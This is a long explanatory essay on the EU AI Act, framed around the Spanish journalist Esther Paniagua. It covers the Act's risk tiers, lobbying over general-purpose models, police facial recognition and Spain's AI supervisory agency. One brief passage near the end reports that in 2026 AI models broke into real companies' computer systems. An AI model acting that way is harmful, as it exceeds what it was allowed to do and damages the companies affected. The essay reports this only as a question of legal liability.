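# Esther Paniagua on the EU AI Act

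## Esther Paniagua and the law she writes about

Esther Paniagua is a Spanish journalist, columnist and author who covers technology and its effects on society. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of AI uses, sets conditions for a longer list and leaves most other uses alone. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the year Paniagua published her book on the fragility of the internet, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

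Paniagua came to technology through science. The Berlin science organisation Falling Walls published a profile, *Esther Paniagua* (2017), when she was one of its press fellows. In it, she describes her start in science journalism as "quite haphazard": a fellowship for a course on environmental reporting led to further training and then to an internship on a national newspaper's science desk. By 2017 she was freelancing for El País and El Mundo. Asked what would change the world, she named artificial intelligence, immunology and genetics. She expected AI to speed up the use of knowledge and "expand our human capacity", but did not mention regulating it.

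Five years later, *Esther Paniagua* (2022), a biographical note from the technology trade fair DES, listed her as a columnist at El País, El Español and the magazine TintaLibre. She also lectured on AI, cybersecurity and investigative journalism at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid and elsewhere. *Retrat d'Esther Paniagua*, an author page in the city magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, adds the technology site Xataka to her outlets and mentions a position on an executive master's degree in AI.

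Paniagua also works as a consultant. In her Womenat profile, *Esther Paniagua*, she offers advisory services to "think tanks, corporations, and public institutions" and lists data regulation and abuse of dominance among her areas of expertise. Her consulting is relevant to her writing on regulation because companies and public bodies both have a stake in how strict the AI Act is. The profile names no clients, and nothing in it points to a conflict of interest over this law.

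### *Error 404* and the missing articles

Paniagua's fullest treatment of digital governance is *Error 404*, a 345-page book published in 2021 by the Madrid publisher Debate. It starts from the possibility of a worldwide internet collapse. According to Hay Festival's event announcement, *Esther Paniagua in conversation with Diego Agudelo*, the book also covers how the internet became a place of control, manipulation and disinformation, and how to reverse that.

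Fundación Bankinter, a foundation for which Paniagua has written reports, summarizes her views on regulation in *From digital users to responsible and aware citizens*. According to the summary, she wants digital governance to be guided by the values a society means to protect rather than by the technology. She also thinks individuals have to take some responsibility, starting with critical thinking taught from childhood, and that governments should set common rules for the largest technology companies without "hyper-regulating". One of her proposals is a digital trade zone open only to those who comply with enforceable rules on privacy, discrimination and human rights.

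That last idea loosely resembles the AI Act, which also makes market access depend on meeting conditions. But the wording is the foundation's and the proposal concerns digital trade in general, so it would be a stretch to read the book as endorsing the Act, let alone any particular article in it.

Searches under Paniagua's name turned up no article, column or interview about the AI Act, so there is no way yet to separate her reporting on the law from her opinions about it. Such pieces may well exist, because the searches did not cover her website or the archives of El País, El Español and TintaLibre, where they would most likely be. El Español's *Los 50 más disruptores 2025* (2025), a yearbook on innovation, names Paniagua as a contributor and carries a column complaining that Europe regulates AI as if it were a technological power, but Alberto Iglesias Fraga signed that column.

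### How the Act sorts AI

The Act takes what its drafters call a risk-based approach, imposing stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. It is usually described as having four levels of risk.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. One is social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
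- **High risk.** These systems are legal, but only under set conditions. Software that assesses whether someone should get a loan is an example.
- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Minimal risk.** A spam filter falls here, and the Act adds no specific duties for it.

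Most of the law's requirements apply to the second level, high-risk systems. *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea*, a guide to the Act by the constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso (2024), calls these duties its "heart". The transparency duties at the third level are very light, according to the trade publication Casadomo (2024). Systems used exclusively for military, defence or research purposes fall outside the Act. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules.

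Who must do what under the law depends mainly on two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program is a deployer, and it has its own duties even if it had no part in writing the code. *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025) lists this as one of five essential points about the law, presumably because a business that only buys AI could easily assume the rules don't apply to it.

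The Act sets maximum fines in three bands. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including the high-risk ones, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to the authorities. For small and medium-sized companies, the *lower* of the two figures applies. A vendor with €1 billion in turnover that breaks the high-risk rules therefore faces a fine of up to €30 million, compared with €300,000 for a small vendor with €10 million in turnover.

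### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill posts in its shops.

The first step is to classify the system. The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes systems meant for recruitment, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task, and a program that converted CVs into a common format might qualify. The ranking tool almost certainly would not, because the exception never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work.

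As the provider, the software company must identify the risks the tool poses and reduce them. It must also examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This matters here because a model trained on past hiring decisions can learn the preferences of past recruiters. The tool needs technical documentation, automatic logs, adequate accuracy and security, and a design that lets a person oversee and override it. The company must then assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database before selling it.

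The provider of a hiring tool assesses it before it goes on sale, and no outside body has to inspect it. Afterwards, the provider must report serious incidents, and national authorities can investigate. Whether that is enough depends largely on how much capacity the authorities have to check providers' assessments.

The supermarket chain, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the tool's performance and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the chain resold the tool under its own brand, it would take on the provider's duties as well.

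If the chain rejects an applicant based on the ranking, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their fundamental rights, health or safety. The Act gives them no right to a different outcome, which they would have to seek under discrimination or data protection law.

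A small change to the product can move it up a risk level. If the company added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the feature would fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines extend to recruitment. It would be illegal however good its documentation, and the company would face the higher band of fines.

### From proposal to amendment

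The Commission presented its proposal, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021 (Martinez and Casanovas, *Etica e IA*, 2024). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, under Spain's presidency of the Council. Accounts differ on when the law was "adopted", because two votes followed. *La primera regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Pérez-Llorca, gives 13 March 2024, the date of the Parliament's vote. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The official text, *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (European Union, 2024), is dated 13 June, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July.

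The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were due to take effect in stages. As Jarroba's *AI Regulation* sets out, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the duties for hiring tools, were due on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027.

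The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were not ready on time, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would wait until standards and other support were available, but would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission was also slow to issue guidance. Economist & Jurist, a Spanish legal publication, dates the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying AI systems to 19 May 2026, eleven weeks before the original deadline.

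The package grew beyond a postponement. Startmag's *Is Brussels giving in to pressure from the US and Big Tech* describes delays to the Act, new exemptions for businesses and a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission's November proposal did not include that ban.

In December 2026, the original bans and the rules for general-purpose models apply. It is less certain whether the supermarket chain and its supplier must meet their high-risk duties yet. Those duties began in August under the 2024 timetable, but the Commission's proposal could delay them until December 2027. The omnibus's final dates remain unconfirmed, so both companies would need to check the amended text in the Official Journal before relying on either date.

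## Binding rules, general-purpose models and lobbying

Among her signed texts, Paniagua comes closest to discussing the AI Act in *El mantra de que la ley mata la innovación es falso*, an El País interview of 28 September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the law. She questions Paul Nemitz, then principal adviser in the Commission's justice department, about who should set limits on AI. Neither mentions the Act, so there is no known record of her views on the risk-based approach, on generative models after ChatGPT or on how companies influenced the Act's wording.

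### The Nemitz interview

Nemitz had worked on both binding and voluntary rules. He led the reform that produced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and negotiated a voluntary code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Paniagua notes that he also belonged to a media policy commission of Germany's Social Democrats.

Nemitz bases his argument on the separation of powers. Democracies divide power among parliaments, courts, the press, universities and civil society so that each can correct the others, and he thinks the largest internet companies weaken several of these checks at once. He says that Google and Facebook take most of the new online advertising revenue that would otherwise go to the press, and that it is hard to find an institution studying the internet's social effects that gets no money from the industry. He concludes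 that parliaments must decide the important questions about fundamental rights, and that companies' ethics codes are no substitute for enforceable law. His example is AI that targets and manipulates voters. He also wants developers to have legal duties for uses they did not intend, which became one of the hardest questions in the talks on general-purpose models.

The headline, "The mantra that law kills innovation is false", quotes Nemitz. He argues that safety rules make a technology acceptable to the public and give companies a reason to make safety better and cheaper. That is plausible, but he supports it only with a general appeal to history, and it shows only that law *can* help innovation, which is a weaker claim than the headline. The GDPR is a difficult case for him. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's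 store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on collecting data their users would rather have kept private, so the count may overstate the loss.

Paniagua's own opinions show only in her questions. In one she remarks that every technology giant has a list of principles for ethical AI, "la cumplan o no" (whether or not it keeps to them). In another she notes that Ireland's data protection authority had just fined WhatsApp €225 million, that it had planned a fine of €50 million until it was forced to go higher, and that people had complained about its inaction. She links to the official decision for the fine and to noyb for the complaints. Noyb is a privacy group that has often fought the Irish authority, so it is good evidence of the grievance but weaker evidence that the authority was at fault.

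Her book also calls for common rules for the largest technology companies. According to Fundación Bankinter, she wants countries to agree on principles of governance too. The strongest position that can be reconstructed from these texts is that voluntary principles do not restrain large companies, so they need enforceable law and an authority willing to enforce it. She also raised the innovation objection when she interviewed Nemitz, but that may not be her own opinion.

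### A model with no single use

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This works for a program built to rank job applicants, but it works badly for a large language model, which can both rank applicants and write poems, and whose developer may never learn about either use.

Suppose the hiring-software company from the earlier example builds its tool on another firm's model. Under the 2021 draft, the hiring company would have had the provider's duties, including checking the training data for bias, without ever seeing most of that data. If all those duties moved to the model's developer instead, the developer would have to answer for thousands of products it did not design.

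The member states took a first position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk uses, and to leave the details to the Commission. Parliament took another route. In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, it gave developers of what it called foundation models duties of their own, whatever the eventual use. They would have to:

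- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- check the quality of their data and its possible biases;
- document the model for the companies that build on it;
- register it in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. In *Riesgos de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial generativa*, Jiménez Linares (2024) lists copyright among the risks of these models, along with disinformation and confusion over content that people can't tell from human work.

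That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that Reuters reported on 18 November, they argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments said they feared untested rules. France and Germany also had domestic companies to consider, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

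They had a real argument, since harm usually comes from a particular use of a model, and a regulator can judge a hiring tool more easily than a model in the abstract. But a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, and a small company building such a product can rarely fix the flaw. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept codes without binding duties.

The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, in talks that Spain chaired for the governments. *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023), a constitutional lawyer's study of the proposed law, already had a separate chapter on foundation models, which the law's first draft had not mentioned.

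The agreed text, which the European Parliament (2024) put before its committees the following February, has two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model reaches the upper level.

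The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the upper level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common estimate of training compute is

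C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C is about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold.

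A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper level because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Fines for breaches can be as high as those for breaking the high-risk rules.

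Parliament therefore got binding duties, though the heaviest ones cover far fewer models than it had wanted. The three governments got codes, but only as a way to show compliance. They also got something close to the penalty-free start they had asked for, because the duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine these providers was not due to begin until a year later.

### What the companies asked for

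The best-documented lobbying is OpenAI's. In June 2023 TIME published papers obtained from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They included a seven-page document OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed as high-risk any system generating content that people might mistake for human work.

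OpenAI got both things it lobbied for. The final Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk by default, and the full high-risk duties fall on whoever turns the model into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. For synthetic content, the Act mostly requires labelling.

OpenAI's paper did not necessarily cause this. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, several governments agreed with them, and there were decent reasons not to regulate every chatbot as strictly as a medical device. OpenAI must still meet the upper level's testing and reporting requirements for its strongest models. The company told TIME that it had supported making foundation models a separate category. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter in public, saying in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. He withdrew the remark within days.

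Mistral's case is more uncomfortable for the governments that defended it. Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, campaigned against strict rules for foundation models, partly by arguing that they would hold back European challengers to the American giants. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument about European independence had served an American company. The deal weakens the claim that lighter rules for Mistral would keep Europe independent of American firms, though it does not prove that the earlier argument was insincere.

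Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The figures measure access rather than influence, but they fit Nemitz's argument in *La democracia en la era de la inteligencia artificial* that the influence of AI companies extends well beyond the technology itself.

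Another criticism is of co-regulation, in which companies help write the detailed rules under a law. *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación* (2025) argues that co-regulation has strengthened the largest platforms, because firms with money, lobbyists and a public voice shaped the idea that regulation and innovation need balancing. The article analyses discourse, so it can show how companies framed the debate but not how much that framing changed any clause.

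The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a fair test of the criticism. Independent experts drafted it, and hundreds of participants, including companies, commented. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A code would have been the main restraint on Meta under the three governments' plan, but the Act gives Meta the same legal duties as the signatories, and it must find another way to show that it meets them. The code can't guarantee that the Commission will act against a company that falls short, which was Paniagua's worry about the Irish regulator.

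### Too strict or too weak

Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School in Madrid, argues against strict rules in *Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (2025), published in Invertia, El Español's business section. He asks whether Spain wants to encourage companies to adopt AI or to build a framework so rigid that it drives away investors and entrepreneurs. He is writing about Spain's plan to fine companies for unlabelled AI-generated content, but he sees the same dilemma across Europe. He says the United States and the United Kingdom approach labelling through self-regulation, cooperation with industry and open technical standards, while the EU prefers to regulate in advance.

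The argument is strongest for small firms. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system selling at about €170,000, or about 4% of the price. But it estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, more than the price of the product. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many sales as a large vendor can.

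The legislators did respond to this. The Spanish law firm ECIJA (2023) pointed to technically simpler conditions for small firms and more proportionate limits on their fines, and the Act lets the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system. But lower fines do little for a company that is trying to follow the rules.

Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*, writes that Spain's draft AI law looks like a copy of the EU regulation. The regulation already applies directly in Spain, so repeating it would add paperwork without protection. Spain still needs a national law for some things, such as penalties and the powers of its authorities.

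It is harder to say whether the Act has already reduced innovation in Europe. Europe trailed the United States in AI investment long before 2021, so a gap today proves little. Companies also had little experience of the most expensive duties when the complaints peaked. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. When the European Commission proposed its digital omnibus that November, most of the high-risk rules had yet to take effect. The companies were forecasting a burden, which was reasonable because the technical standards were late and nobody could say exactly what compliance would involve. But the delay in the standards is an argument for a later start more than for weaker duties. Economist & Jurist's *AI Act y Ómnibus Digital* describes the reform that Parliament backed in March 2026 as limited but significant.

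The criticism that detailed rules quickly become outdated is better supported, mostly by evidence about the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, competed with the best models in the world. It used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the formula above comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. So within a year of the Act's entry into force, some strong models fell below the threshold, and many models above it no longer stood out. The Commission can correct for this by designating models and moving the threshold, provided its officials keep up.

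Other critics think the Act protects rights too weakly. In *The legal regulation of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe*, Díaz Galán (2025) calls both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI decisive but insufficient steps. The clearest examples are in policing. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, but with exceptions. It also bans systems that infer someone's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, yet police may still categorise such data, according to the European Commission's guide to the law. In an emergency, as ECIJA pointed out, police can deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity assessment, although the Act adds a safeguard against misuse.

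The rules also leave gaps in everyday uses of AI. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy certain high-risk systems, but the supermarket chain with its CV-ranking tool does not have to. Spain's bill would go a little further for public bodies by creating an inventory of the AI systems they use in administrative procedures (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

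The two sets of critics disagree most directly about liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier for victims to prove in court that an AI system they could not inspect had caused the damage, but dropped it in 2025. This spared companies an additional law and left victims without that help.

The question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models broke into real companies' computer systems. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish AI experts say these break-ins should be called cybercrimes and demand direct legal liability for the developers. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it gives victims no compensation. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, but they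 let only individuals claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. That excludes a hacked company and a job applicant whom a biased program ranked last.

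## Spain's Council presidency and its AI supervisory agency

There is no known article or interview in which Paniagua discusses Spain's Council presidency, the official who led its negotiations or the agency Spain created to supervise AI.

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI until the end of 2023, led the talks on the Act for the member states. AlgorithmWatch's *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (2023) quotes her as saying that Spain wanted to be among the "protagonists" of digital change rather than its witnesses. Spain set up its agency before the law it would enforce was final, and hoped to finish that law during its Council presidency, from July to December 2023. That August, Salvador Esteban, a senior official under Artigas, said of this goal, "We will try", according to Newsbook's *Europa debe liderar el desarrollo de una inteligencia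 artificial* (2023).

### What a presidency can decide

A Council presidency gives a country control over the timetable and the drafting, but no extra votes. Its officials chair most meetings, write the compromise texts and speak for all the governments in the trilogue, the closed talks with Parliament and the Commission. They must stay within a mandate that the governments' ambassadors have agreed, and go back to the ambassadors before conceding more.

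The voting rules shaped what Artigas could offer. The Council could approve the Act with 15 of the 27 member states, provided they represented 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it took at least four states with more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy, which were resisting binding rules for foundation models, have almost half the EU's people but were one state short of the four needed to block it. Artigas could win a vote without all three if no other state joined them, but that would have been a poor start for a law their authorities would have to enforce.

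Businesses also wanted a say. Real Instituto Elcano's *Políticas principales de digitalización durante la presidencia española* (2023), dated ten days before the deal, includes the question of how Europe could strike a balance that let its companies grow.

The presidency could not make the December deal final either. It was provisional until the member states and Parliament ratified it, as Ayuso and Fernández de Lis (2023) reported in El País. Three days after the talks ended, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text in February 2024, when Belgium held the presidency.

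The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública describes the Act as a law promoted under the Spanish presidency. That is a fair description of the final deal, but the Commission wrote the proposal, and the governments had agreed on their first common position a year earlier, under the Czech presidency.

Spain has also influenced the Act while not holding the Council presidency. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, as part of the package amending the Act. The ban began as a Spanish amendment, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los 'deepfakes'* (2026). This is the government's account of its own success, and popular bans usually come from more than one source.

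### The December talks and live facial recognition

The final trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended late on Friday 8 December. The Diplomat in Spain (2024) gives its length as 38 hours, in a report on an event with Carlos Romero Duplá, a Spanish diplomat who took part. The negotiators met for about 22 hours from Wednesday afternoon, stopped on Thursday and met for about 14 more on Friday, which matches the 36 hours given in other accounts. Reuters reported "almost 24" hours and then "nearly 15", which adds up to just under 39. The difference is probably due to rounding and how people counted the breaks.

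The negotiators had largely settled the rules for general-purpose models by Thursday. En Segundos (2023) reported that the last obstacles concerned biometric surveillance and its use by the police.

Live facial recognition uses cameras in a public place to compare each passing face with a watchlist. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a busy place. If the cameras in a large station check 100,000 faces a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, the police get 100 false matches a day, perhaps while looking for one suspect. A perfectly accurate system would still be a problem, because people might avoid a demonstration if they expected the police to identify everyone there.

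The Commission's 2021 draft banned live use by police, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing serious threats and catching suspects of certain crimes. The governments wanted to keep such exceptions. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove them all.

Spain defended the exceptions in the trilogue, but as chair it had to defend the governments' mandate. Its stance is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted for its own police, and no separate Spanish position is documented.

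Parliament's negotiators gave way on the complete ban in return for court authorisation and a narrow list of uses, as Ayuso and Fernández de Lis reported. Under the final Act, police may use live recognition only for:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
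- locating or identifying someone suspected of one of 16 types of serious crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

If police believe a kidnapper is taking a child through a particular station, they need permission from a judge or an independent authority before using the system. The permission must limit the search to certain places, times and people. In an emergency, they can switch the system on first and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. They must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights, and they can't make a decision that harms someone based only on a match.

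Each country must pass a law allowing live recognition before its police can use it. Countries can also set stricter limits or not allow it at all.

The compromise is narrower than the Commission's draft, which covered 32 types of crime if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament also won bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Parliament's biggest loss may have been over recorded footage, since people who attend a demonstration may care as much about being identified the following week as on the day. Under the high-risk rules, police can search recordings for a face with permission that they may request up to 48 hours late, and they need no permission for the first identification of a suspect.

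After the deal, Artigas said that citizens could now decide what AI may and may not do, according to El Cronista's *La UE pacta la primera ley de IA en el mundo*. National parliaments will decide much of what is allowed in facial recognition. In a 2024 article for the *Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital*, Artigas argued that AI needs global governance.

### An agency before its law

Spain announced its supervisory agency, AESIA, in December 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The budget law for 2022 authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency, according to the preamble in BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). In December 2022, a law on start-ups provided for its creation. The government approved the agency's statute by royal decree on 22 August 2023, and it took effect on 3 September, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). The government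 chose A Coruña, in Galicia, as the agency's seat.

On this basis, the prime minister's office calls Spain the first European country with an AI supervisory agency in La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026). The agency's director, Ignasi Belda, goes further in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), saying that Spain "is designing AI governance in Europe".

Early plans gave AESIA about 40 initial staff and a budget of €5 million. Its current figures are unconfirmed. AESIA's *Información Institucional* lists the agency's work as supervision, advice, awareness and training. AESIA can do the last three without any new law, but fines require legislation. The Act sets the maximum amounts and leaves each country to write its own penalty rules, and under the Spanish constitution parliament must create administrative offences because a royal decree isn't enough.

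### The trial scheme

Spain was also early to help companies comply. A decree of November 2023 set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try to meet new rules under official guidance. Spain had used sandboxes before. Ponce Solé's *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios* (2026) covers national schemes for financial technology, electricity, research, start-ups and automated vehicles as well as AI.

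In April 2025 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) provisionally chose 12 high-risk systems for a scheme in which their developers would work through the Act's requirements, such as risk management, data checks and human oversight, and officials would turn the experience into technical guides. Eleven systems had completed the scheme by its closing event on 12 June 2026, where the ministry said the guides were already available.

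The guides may prove to be the most useful thing Spain has produced on the Act, because the European technical standards were late and a small company selling a CV-ranking program needs to know what an acceptable risk assessment looks like. But the guides are not binding, and a company that follows them could still fail to comply. We can also learn little about enforcement from the scheme, since its companies volunteered and a regulator mostly has to worry about those that don't.

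### The bill that ran out of time

The law that AESIA needed moved slowly. The government approved a first draft in March 2025 and said it would treat the draft as urgent, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). The EU AI Act's deadline for naming national authorities and setting penalties passed that August, but the cabinet did not send a bill to parliament until 26 May 2026.

The text, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), has 41 articles and splits supervision among several bodies:

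- AESIA would supervise most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring.
- The data protection agency, AEPD, would take biometric identification and border control.
- The General Council of the Judiciary would take AI used in the courts.
- Existing regulators would keep the products they already oversee. The central bank would cover the financial system, as the minister explained in a summary by La Moncloa (2026).

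AESIA would therefore supervise the hiring-software company, and the AEPD would supervise a police force that uses facial-recognition cameras. The Commission would continue to supervise general-purpose models, which the bill does not cover.

The bill would also let these authorities impose fines. It went to the economy committee in June, with amendments due by the 30th. Parliament holds no ordinary sessions in July and August, and as an organic law, a type reserved for matters such as fundamental rights, the bill needed an absolute majority in the lower house. When the legislature ended, more than 300 pending initiatives lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), published on 5 October. The AI bill very probably lapsed too, since nothing indicates that it passed in the few weeks available, but this is unconfirmed. If so, the next parliament would have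 to start again with a new bill.

As of December 2026, AESIA is not known to have fined anyone under the Act. Its visible work has been guidance and advice. The Act's bans still bind companies in Spain, but a company that AESIA fined today would have a strong argument that no Spanish law had given the agency the power to fine it.

Other countries started later than Spain but passed their laws sooner. Denmark passed its implementing law in May 2025 and relied on existing authorities, and Italy passed a national AI law that September. Spain had a head start in building an institution, but passing legislation turned out to be the slower part.

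Older laws fill some of the gap. In 2025 the AEPD used data protection law to fine someone €2,000 for spreading an AI-generated nude image of a real person. In his Invertia column on deepfake fines, Enrique Dans doubts that even a fully equipped AESIA could do much about an election deepfake spread from a server abroad. He is right about anonymous individuals in other countries but less so about companies, because the Act covers foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU, and most large ones have offices or assets there.

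### Independence and resources

AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, through the secretariat of state that runs Spain's AI policy, and the secretary of state chairs the agency. Spanish law has a separate category for independent authorities, which includes the AEPD, but the government did not put AESIA in it.

The government's own bill is the best evidence that this matters. According to its preamble, the bill brings in the AEPD and the judicial council because the Act requires supervisors with a special independent status for policing, borders and justice. AESIA would continue to supervise uses such as hiring and education, although a job applicant may have as much at stake as a traveller at a border.

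The ministry also has an interest in AI doing well. In presenting the bill, the government advertised more than €1.5 billion for deploying AI and a public language model in Spanish. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024) describes the agency as fundamental to capturing AI's benefits while minimising its risks. These two aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when AESIA has to investigate the ministry or a company it has funded.

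In February 2023, before the statute existed, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, criticised the plans as very friendly to industry, with little room for civil society. AESIA has since set up an advisory committee of about thirty experts to consider AI's relation to women, children, disinformation and work (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026)). This answers part of the criticism, though advisers can't open an investigation. In June 2026, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the final bill also worried the top data protection authority.

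Formal independence would not have been enough. The Irish regulator that Paniagua raised with Nemitz was legally independent, but people still complained about its inaction. An authority also needs enough specialists to read a large company's technical file and challenge it. The bill would have let AESIA temporarily take over from certain product regulators that reported a lack of means, and give others technical help, but with 40 people it would have had few to spare.
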